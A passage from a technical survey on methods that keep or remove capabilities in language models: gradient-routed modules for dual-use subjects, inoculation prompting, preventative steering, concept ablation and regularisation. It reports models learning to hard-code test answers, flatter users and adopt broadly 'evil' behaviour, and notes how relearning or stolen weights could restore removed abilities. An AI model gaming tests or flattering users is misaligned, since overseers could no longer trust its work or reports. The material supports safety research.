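Ablating $d$ leaves a third of the correct output. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead, the model would have no designated parameters and would train only on the unlabelled half, so $g$ would reach 1 and the model would produce the full correct output. With designated parameters, if most of the labelled examples came first, $d$ would already be close to 1 when the unlabelled ones arrived, and $g$ would hardly change.

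If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the designated parameters are inactive on unlabelled examples, because they cannot then reduce the error. Cloud and colleagues' comparison with DEMix supports this prediction. DEMix gives each kind of data its own module, and only one module per layer is active at a time. The module for retain data processed the unlabelled target stories alone, and it learned them. Deleting the other module removed target knowledge only when every target story had a label.

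Real networks may do better than the toy model because other training data interfere with what the general parameters learn. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) makes this argument about a related design, in which some neurons are shared and others are reserved for particular sources. The shared neurons are active on every document, so updates from unrelated text keep disturbing any specialised fact stored there. The reserved neurons are disturbed much less and fit the fact sooner. After that, nothing reinforces the copy in the shared neurons, and it decays.

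Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They gave the trained model new stories without masking and measured gradient size relative to parameter size. Spanish text mostly updated the designated parameters, and English text mostly updated the general ones. But the general parameters received updates of nearly the same size from both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up there. The model had also been trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows how an established division maintains itself but not how one forms when labels are missing.

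They also measured how much target knowledge leaks into the general parameters. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish to find how much Spanish text corresponds to a given loss. In one SGTM run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns in full from whatever the filter misses.

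Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The designated part had the same number of heads and neurons at every size, so extra room for Spanish does not explain the trend. But the absolute figures are probably too low, because Shilov and colleagues did not apply their usual correction here for ablation lowering the probability of all target words. English and Spanish are also easier to separate than biology and medicine.

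### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The target data were the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers treated a random 10% of the other articles as labelled retain data and the remaining 90% as unlabelled. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed the biology articles and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

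The table converts each final loss into a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low penalty on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

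SGTM removed the most biology, and it damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did but more than the weak one. Its loss of general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% of training compute in this comparison, and 6% in the paper's headline figure. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the compute saved on biology to train on other articles, so choosing SGTM over weak filtering means a penalty about 15 percentage points higher. Raising the share of biology removed from 95% to 99% may or may not justify that. The case for SGTM is stronger when the classifier misses a lot. In the bilingual experiments, SGTM removed more than filtering whenever the classifier missed any target text, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of it.

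The relearning test used equal parts target and retain data. Undoing RMU took 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, while the SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, equivalent to two-thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the whole Wikipedia dataset.

Part of this resistance could come from SGTM's slightly weaker general ability. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match SGTM's loss on general knowledge. SGTM then needed about as much text as the weak filter. Its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was still in the general parameters but poorly expressed. The rest came back no faster than in a model that had never trained on the biology articles.

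The capability also has to work when its parameters are switched on, and the default version did badly at this. Before ablation, the model's penalty on biology was already 85%, so a trusted biologist would have received a model that knew little biology. Letting target data update more of the shared parameters and enlarging the designated part reduced this penalty to 30%. After ablation, the penalty was 88%, somewhat lower than with filtering. Stricter isolation weakens the capability when its parameters are on, presumably because a few dozen neurons per layer can't learn a whole science without the rest of the network.

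### Separate modules for separate capabilities

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), published in July 2026, for access control from the start. They add several small modules to each layer, one for each restricted subject, alongside a large core that is always active. If a layer receives the input $h_{\text{in}}$, its output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

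where $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core's switch, $m_1$, is always 1. With four restricted subjects, a virologist's version of the model might use the switches $(1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ and the public version $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Four switches allow 16 versions from one training run.

Three settings control the routing during training:

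- *Auxiliary factor* sets how often training draws on each restricted dataset. Restricted text is rare, so oversampling it gives a module more to learn from. The method cuts general text by the same amount to keep the total compute constant.
- *Auxiliary spread* is the probability that a batch of restricted text also updates the core and other shared parameters. It always updates the matching module.
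- *Core robustness* is the probability that a batch of general text also switches on and updates one module, chosen at random. This teaches the model to handle general text whichever modules are on.

Anthropic's plain-language account simplifies the method by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on restricted text. In the main experiment, half of the batches of restricted text still updated those weights.

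Auxiliary spread controls the same trade-off as in SGTM. Roland and colleagues measured it on children's stories using the compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. Raising the spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89 before relearning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after it. At the top setting, the core had learned nearly everything and ablation was only hiding that knowledge. Core robustness works best in the middle of its range. At 0, general performance dropped from 0.98 to 0.87 when a module was on, and at 1 the core came to rely on the modules and fell to 0.79 without them.

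The story experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and Simple Stories, a set of about 2 million generated stories labelled with 48 topics. Four of these topics had their own modules. The filtering results come from separate models, each trained on the general stories plus at most one of the four topics. The adapter method first trains a model without the restricted topics, then adds an adapter for each. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to make maximally uncertain predictions on target text.

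| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM closely matches filtering in every column. The adapter method scores lower on removed topics, but its general performance is also lower, so it isn't clearly better at removal. DEMix has no shared core, so each module had to learn basic English from its own small share of the stories.

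One prompt described a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the module for alien encounters on, the GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard, and with the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20, performance on general stories and retained topics stayed roughly constant, but removal became slightly weaker because each module had less text to learn from.

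### Four dual-use subjects

The more realistic experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented specialised or proprietary code. The training data contained about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted material. Without these papers, a module might have seemed to hold knowledge of virology when it mostly held the conventions of academic writing.

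GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, and was about as resistant to relearning. It needed one training run, whereas filtering needed five. Fine-tuning mostly restored what MaxEnt had removed. In sample sentences, switching off a module made the model worse mainly at predicting specialist words such as "fission" and "viral", and barely affected ordinary grammar.

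Adapters did as well as GRAM here, and they are simpler, since a developer can add them to a filtered model without changing pretraining. But combining four adapters made the model worse on every kind of text, while GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules active, even though it had never trained in that configuration. Adapters may therefore be enough for a company that wants one restricted version and one specialist version, while GRAM suits a company that needs many combinations of subjects.

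### Missing labels and larger models

GRAM also suppressed the removed subjects better than filtering or adapters when Roland and colleagues took away half of the labels in an experiment with 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text. GRAM kept all its modules on for such text and updated everything, so that absorption could occur. With the restricted modules off, its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both alternatives. It scored 0.96 on general text, slightly below their 0.99. The researchers had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size to get good results, so the method needs some tuning when labels are incomplete.

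These ratios describe performance before any relearning, so they are weaker evidence of removal than the fully labelled results. The unlabelled half of the data was also chosen at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a dangerous procedure described in everyday language. Absorption may be weaker for text unlike the labelled examples, which Roland and colleagues list as an open question. The experiments with "California" and the 20 virology tokens suggest that absorption extends at least to closely related text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that routing in reinforcement learning could limit kinds of cheating that the monitor never caught.

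GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects and recovered less in the relearning test. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on virology text mostly by learning general English, which no method tries to remove, while large models gain more from knowledge specific to virology and so lose more without it.

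The trend is encouraging but easy to overstate. The relearning test used about half a million tokens per subject at every model size. That was around a fifth of each subject's training text for the smallest models and 0.2% for the largest, so some of the increase in resistance comes from the test becoming relatively weaker. The ratios also compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The two largest sizes had only one run each. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on retained virology, which the researchers attribute to changing how they combined gradients without changing how much they oversampled virology text.

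### Categories, overlap and stolen weights

As with filtering, a developer has to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining, so there will be no switch for a concern that appears later. Ghosal and colleagues' design partly avoids this limitation. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In every layer, they gave each article its own random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, alongside 500 shared ones. The developer can decide after training which article to switch off. Switching off an article removed facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contained, much as retraining without it would.

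That is the right behaviour for a copyright claim, but less so for hazardous knowledge. Removing virology would require finding every article that teaches it, and whatever many articles share would still be in the common neurons. However, Ghosal and colleagues report that removal of a larger source, the Harry Potter books, withstood a relearning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than 10 steps.

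A model with its virology module off, like a filtered model, may still work out part of the missing material from general biology. Cloud and colleagues hope routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. One exchange in the comments on a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues was about whether GRAM would still help once models can learn continually or rederive what they lack. The reply was that a company running its own model could watch for large amounts of virology in prompts, and that forcing an attacker to supply it at least makes misuse harder. That seems right for a hosted model with good monitoring, but it offers little protection once an attacker can run the model privately.

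The relearning tests simulate a weak attacker. Half a million tokens is about the length of a few books, and even undoing SGTM, which needed 92 million tokens, took only 350 updates of a small model. Nobody knows yet how the separation is affected by instruction tuning, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. If that training includes conversations about virology while the module is on, the core could pick up some of the restricted knowledge. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is unsure whether it will.

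Switching a module off does not delete it from the stored weights. Roland and colleagues replaced the on–off switch with a dial running from 0 to 1. As they turned it up, the restricted ability returned smoothly to roughly the level of an ordinary model. This lets a developer grant partial access, but anyone who stole the complete weights could also restore the ability, without target data or fine-tuning. A company that publishes a model's weights can avoid the problem by deleting the modules first. A company that serves both versions itself could store the modules separately and load them only on the machines that serve trusted users. A thief who copied the weights from any other machine would then get only the ablated model, but the company would lose some of the convenience of running a single model for everyone.

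## Changing the prompt or the activations during fine-tuning

Separate modules have to be in place before pretraining, but many problems first appear when a developer fine-tunes an already trained model. The fine-tuning answers may teach something useful and something harmful at once, as when a well-documented program contains a security hole. Filtering out such answers removes the useful lesson along with the harmful one. Three methods from 2025 keep every answer and instead change the prompts or activations during training. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations, and concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes unwanted directions from them. The developer stops making the change after training, so the model then runs like any other.

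### Requesting the behaviour in the training prompt

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had the same idea at about the same time. They agreed to call it inoculation prompting and published separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

Suppose a training prompt contains a request for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, along with one test, that `larger(3, 7)` equals 7. The answer in the dataset is a cheat that returns 7 for any input. Wichers and colleagues keep such answers unchanged and add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". At deployment, the prompt contains only the request for the function.

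The proposed explanation is that the added sentence lowers the loss on the cheating part of the answer. Without the sentence, a model that normally solves problems gives the cheating answer a low probability, and training can raise that probability by making the model more inclined to cheat everywhere. With the sentence, cheating is what an obedient model would do, so training changes the weights less. The sentence doesn't make Python syntax more predictable, so the model still has to learn that.

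Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then tried to teach a model only one of the two habits. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered new questions in English, often in capitals. After training with a prompt about capitals, it answered in ordinary Spanish. They repeated the experiment with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. With a system prompt that asked for concise answers, the model trained with the Spanish prompt gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English, a combination that never occurs in the training data. Without the request to be concise, the figure was 35%.

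They also tried to prevent emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated it for three datasets (insecure code, reward hacks on harmless tasks, and statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos). The models kept the narrow behaviors, presumably because the prompt described general malice and not, for example, flawed code. The model trained on insecure code still wrote it without the prompt. A more specific prompt about subtle errors in code also worked against emergent misalignment, but a similar one that didn't mention the errors did not.

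Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings, using several prompts in each. They also measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. The last column shows the correlation between this measurement and the protection the prompt later gave, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Effect of inoculation | Correlation |
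|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems with hard-coded answers | passing only the visible test | more correct solutions and less cheating | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | giving higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy | 0.90 |
| Maths problems where the user is always right | agreeing with wrong solutions | less agreement with most prompts that called the user's solution correct | 0.57 |
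| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | harassment | four of five prompts beat a safety instruction added only at test time | 0.69 |

With two of the four prompts, the model solved more coding problems after fine-tuning than before, even though every training answer was a cheat. With four unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, it did much worse.

### How much the model still has to learn

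Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the effect. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$. The original model is $M_0$, the inoculated one is $M_s$, the ordinary context is $C_0$, and $C_s$ is the context with the inoculation prompt. If training brings the model to the level of the trait in the data, $T^*$, then

$$T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\big(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\big)$$

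where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from the training context to the ordinary one.

In an invented example with $k = 1$, the original model scores 20 for flattery and the training answers score 80, so ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's score to 80. If a prompt already raises the original model's score to 70, training adds only 10 points, and the model scores 30 once the prompt is removed. If the prompt raises the score to 90, training subtracts 10 points, and the model ends at 10 without the prompt, lower than where it started.

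The formula also applies to traits the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were playful and brief, and inoculated against brevity. The model learned almost as much playfulness as with ordinary training and almost none of the brevity. When the training answers were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic and the prompt had brought out both traits. Across 32 combinations of training data, prompt and trait, $k$ was close to 1.

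Tan and colleagues have good evidence that a prompt works through what the model already associates with it. They taught a Qwen model to speak German when the prompt named it Alice and Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." It still spoke Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. When they skipped the first stage and trained with the same prompt, the model spoke German as Bob too.

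Other results fit less well. None of the prompts made the original Qwen 2 base model cheat in the coding setting, yet they protected it, perhaps because the model was learning to follow instructions during the same training. Small changes of wording can also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Tan and colleagues trained a model on number lists generated by a model that loved owls. Training on such lists can pass on the preference. Prompts about loving owls blocked the transfer, and so did a prompt about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not.

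A rival explanation is that the model learns the trait in full but ties it to the training prompt. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this on answers written to be "evil". If any distinctive context were enough, unrelated prompts should also protect against the trait, but models trained with random sentences kept 97% of the evil behaviour, and those trained with neutral sentences kept 95%. Context still plays some part. Changing the system prompt at test time removed most of the evil behaviour left after inoculation, and Dubiński and colleagues found that other system prompts can bring misalignment back. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the balance probably depends on the prompt and the data.

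Inoculating every example adds to this problem, because the model never sees good behaviour without the request for bad behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) gave the 5% of examples that were free of the unwanted trait varied prompts that did not ask for it. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of training and inoculated the rest. In six settings, this reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, and on average the models kept more of the desired one. Treating a bad example as clean made the unwanted trait more common, while inoculating a clean one did little harm, so inoculation is the safer choice when a developer is unsure whether an example is clean.

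### Adding a trait vector

Some traits are easier to demonstrate than to request. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, introduced preventative steering, which works directly on the activations. The trait vector is the same difference in average activations that developers can use to monitor fine-tuning:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{helpful}}$$

Grant and colleagues followed the original method and averaged only over questions where a second model judged the answer evil under the evil instructions but not under the helpful ones.

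During fine-tuning, they add the vector to the activations $h$ of one layer at every token:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the steering strength. The vector stays fixed while the weights change, and after training the model runs without it. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 evil answers from the original project's data while steering layer 20 of its 28 layers. A language model then scored the results for evil from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 91.7. Steering lowered it to 63.3 at $\epsilon = 1$, to 33.3 at $\epsilon = 2$ and to 2.8 at $\epsilon = 9$.

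To measure the drawback of this near-perfect result, Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. They then chose strengths at which steering and inoculation blocked about the same share of the capitals. For each example, they picked the inoculation prompt at random from a set of three, which protects less than using one fixed prompt.

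| Measurement | No defence | Inoculation | Steering, $\epsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training on moderately evil answers | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Evil score after training on very evil answers | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Use of capitals after training on capitalised answers | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Loss on evil answers before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Change in activations along $v$ after training | +5.7 | +2.2 | −7.0 |

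At these strengths, the two defences are about equally effective and unselective. Stronger versions of either almost eliminated the evil answers but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

The ranking also varies between models and traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 0.9 after training with inoculation and 55.8 after training with steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Steering did better than inoculation on models that already had the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model already trained to be very evil and trained it further on the same data. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered the final evil score by 61.0 points, and the bank of three prompts lowered it by 0.7. Single fixed prompts also lowered existing traits, but much less than steering.

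### Deleting unwanted directions

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning, whereas preventative steering adds them. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find unwanted directions. The first fine-tunes the model normally, subtracts the original model's activations from the new ones, and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they differ most. The second searches the features of a sparse autoencoder. In both cases, a person reads the texts that score highest or lowest on each direction and decides whether it represents something the model shouldn't use. For a model trained on insecure code, some directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.

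The model then goes through fine-tuning with those directions projected out. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unwanted directions, the projection is

$$h' = (I - AA^{\top})\,h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With a single direction $v$ of length 1, this becomes $h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$. Take $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $v \cdot h = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. The gradient passes back through the same projection, so it can't push the activations along $v$ either.

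kh4dien and colleagues tested CAFT on three tasks:

- Writing insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.
- Choosing the pronoun that fits a sentence grammatically, when in every training example the pronoun also matched a gender stereotype about the person's profession.
- Answering one of two multiple-choice questions shown together, when the training data did not settle which one mattered.

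For the second and third tasks, the test questions reversed the misleading pattern. Accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and the autoencoder features worked best. On insecure code, the main reported result is a tenfold fall in misaligned answers, and the models could still write vulnerable code. Principal components worked better than autoencoder features on this task, reducing misaligned answers 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B.

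CAFT might reduce misalignment only by slowing learning. To test this, kh4dien and colleagues compared it with training on fewer insecure examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than comparison models that were equally likely to write vulnerable code. Directions that a person selected also worked better than random directions or the largest ones, which suggests that the selection matters.

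The method can still fail if the model finds a way around the projection or learns some other unwanted rule. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) later compared methods across nine settings and found that inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave better trade-offs than CAFT on average. The results varied a lot between settings, and the confidence intervals were wide.

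### Why adding and deleting can both reduce a trait

Kei, a commenter on the post by kh4dien and colleagues, asked why apparently opposite operations have similar outcomes. A toy model suggests an answer. Let $a$ be the strength of the trait in the activations the model produces by itself, starting at 0, and let $x$ be the strength that later layers receive. The training answers correspond to a trait strength of 1, so the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x)^2$.

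With ordinary training, $x = a$ and $a$ rises to 1. Steering supplies the trait from outside, which removes the incentive to strengthen it. In this case $x = a + \epsilon$, so training stops when $a = 1 - \epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 2$, $a = -1$, and the model leans away from the trait once the vector is removed. With deletion, $x = 0$ whatever the value of $a$, so changing $a$ can't reduce the loss and $a$ stays at 0.

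Grant and colleagues' measurements fit the steering part of this explanation. Before training, the gradient on evil data pushed the activations towards $v$, and adding the vector reversed the push. The reversed push had mostly faded by the end of training, as expected if the model had been adjusting to the vector. The final activations were further from evil than the original model's.

The toy model also explains why steering can raise the loss, which is awkward for the usual description of these methods. Bhalla and colleagues describe steering and inoculation as "explaining away" a trait, so that less of it remains to be learned. In that case both should make the harmful answers easier to predict, but at $\epsilon = 2$ steering made them harder. Grant and colleagues point out that

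$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L} \cdot v$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens. The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the total push along $v$ changes sign. Beyond that point, the vector supplies more of the trait than the answers contain, and training pushes back. In their main example, the lowest loss was at $\epsilon = 0.75$, while protection kept improving up to $\epsilon = 9$.

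Real models can learn a trait in more than one way, which the toy model leaves out. When Grant and colleagues only removed the gradient along the evil vector at every layer, the model became about as evil as before (89.6, compared with 90.0). When they forced that part of the gradient to point away from evil, the score fell to 0.5, although doing this for longer destroyed the model's coherence. CAFT must therefore work by more than blocking the gradient along one direction. It also deletes directions, usually several, from the activations passed to later layers. Running CAFT with only the forward or only the backward projection would help show which part matters.

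These differences affect what the final weights are likely to contain. A steered model has probably learned to offset the trait while keeping the mechanism that produces it. An inoculated model has changed less along the trait direction, though it may have learned to show the trait when the prompt resembles the training prompt. A CAFT model has learned its task without the deleted directions, but these become active again after training, along with whatever the original model used them for. The toy model predicts that steering would offset a trait that was present before fine-tuning, while CAFT would leave it unchanged.

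Projection can also change how a model stores a concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that projecting out a concept in image classifiers can make it undetectable to linear probes but leave it readable by a probe that also uses squares and products of activations. If a linear probe failed to detect a concept after CAFT, that would therefore be weak evidence that CAFT had removed it.

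### What a developer must know, and how mistakes show up

Inoculation prompting requires the developer to describe the unwanted trait, and it works best if the model can already display that trait on request. Riché and colleagues tested it in three settings where prompting fails to elicit the trait: a cipher the model had never learned, hate speech it refused to write, and a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these settings, while preventative steering worked in two of the three. In their own method, they trained an adapter on examples of the trait, attached it with frozen weights during the main fine-tuning, and then removed it. This suppressed the trait in all three settings, but it requires a separate dataset of those examples.

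Preventative steering needs contrasting answers with and without the trait, as well as a choice of layer and steering strength. CAFT requires the least knowledge of how the model will misbehave, since the developer can look for suspicious directions without having seen a misaligned answer. But it takes much more interpretation, and it failed on a pair of questions about subject–verb agreement and pronouns because the researchers could not separate the features for these similar grammatical ideas.

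Checks that take little compute can catch many bad choices before the full run. For example, a developer can sample answers from the original model with each candidate prompt and discard prompts that don't bring out the behaviour. The prompt also has to reflect any condition under which the behaviour appears in the data. When Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code that appeared only after a trigger phrase, the general "evil" prompt had little effect. A prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when the user's message contains an unusual token worked much better, even though it didn't name the trigger.

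When using steering, the developer can measure whether the vector reverses the gradient along the trait direction. In Grant and colleagues' tests, this measurement correctly predicted that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that a sycophancy vector would hardly protect against evil. The measurement is not always reliable, since the hallucination vector shifted the gradient strongly in Qwen2.5-7B but gave little protection.

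If the prompt or vector used during training is irrelevant to the trait, the trained model shows the trait about as strongly as it would with no defence. A random vector of the same length as the evil one left 98% of the evil behaviour. An intervention that is too broad stops the model from learning something useful. To check for this, it helps to plant a harmless habit in a trial dataset, as with the capital letters, and see whether the model learns it. An intervention that is too strong makes the model incoherent. At $\epsilon = 100$, the steered model produced strings of unrelated words and code.

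### Tests the original experiments left out

Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues tested behaviour thoroughly, using new questions and system prompts, measuring general abilities, and checking whether inoculated models complied more readily with harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. Neither group ran a relearning test or looked for the trait in the finished model's activations. Tan and colleagues distinguish inoculation from unlearning because the trait may still leak into the model. kh4dien and colleagues' results for CAFT are also behavioural, covering misalignment rates, code scores and accuracy on reversed questions. Grant and colleagues also measured the final activations for preventative steering, but their main experiments did not include a relearning test.

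A relearning test should compare the treated model with a reference model fine-tuned on the same prompts with clean answers, and the retraining should use no added prompt, vector or projection. An inoculated model might pick up the trait sooner than the reference if it already has the habit under another prompt. A steered model could relearn the trait more slowly than the reference, even if the mechanism behind it is fully intact, because retraining must first undo any counterweight the model has.

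## Regularisation penalties and interleaved data

Inoculation and steering change what a model receives during fine-tuning. Developers can also leave the prompts and activations alone and change what training minimises. Regularisation adds a cost $R$ to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. When two solutions fit the training examples about equally well, training favours the one with the smaller penalty. Interleaving mixes benign examples into the fine-tuning data. It has a similar effect because a solution that handles those examples badly has a higher total loss.

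### Weight decay and memorised answers

Weight decay is a very common penalty. It discourages large weights with the term $R = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$, so each update also shrinks every weight slightly.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what a regularisation penalty does inside small networks. The networks were trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes over the data, their accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

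The final network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating around a circle, using waves of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues removed those frequencies from the outputs of earlier checkpoints to see when the network began to depend on them. The dependence started after about 1,400 passes, but accuracy on unseen pairs didn't jump until between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorised answers. This delayed jump, called grokking, took much longer with less weight decay and did not happen without regularisation.

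*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that when the dataset is large, a general circuit tends to need smaller weights than a memorising one to produce the same outputs, so weight decay strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorising one. Weight decay penalises the size of weights whether or not they support memorisation, so a developer can rely on it only when the unwanted structure needs larger weights than the alternative.

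### Penalising one structure directly

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, penalised a particular structure in BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests". These heads normally appear quite suddenly, and the model's grammar improves soon afterwards. The researchers added up the attention between related words and put the total into the loss:

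$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

where $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model has to prefer the acceptable sentence of a pair, so guessing scores 0.50.

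| Training | Loss on hidden words | Language understanding | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The suppressed model learned another way to predict words. Its loss dropped at around 6,000 steps, earlier than the main drop in ordinary training, and it became better at using long contexts at the same point. Chen and colleagues conclude that it was relying on the meaning of distant words instead of local grammar. It also kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing on the grammar test, so suppressing the visible structure did not remove all of the associated ability.

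Whether the structure came back depended on when the penalty was lifted. After a brief suppression, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model was slightly better, although this advantage faded with longer training. If the penalty was lifted after the replacement strategy had formed, the usual sudden rise in grammatical attention did not occur. Lifting it while the replacement was still forming produced the worst models.

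### Penalising drift from a trusted model

Developers who fine-tune a chat model rarely know which structure to penalise, but they usually have a trusted earlier version of the model. They can penalise the new model for giving different predictions. The usual measure, which *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) also uses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the gap between the two models' log-probabilities:

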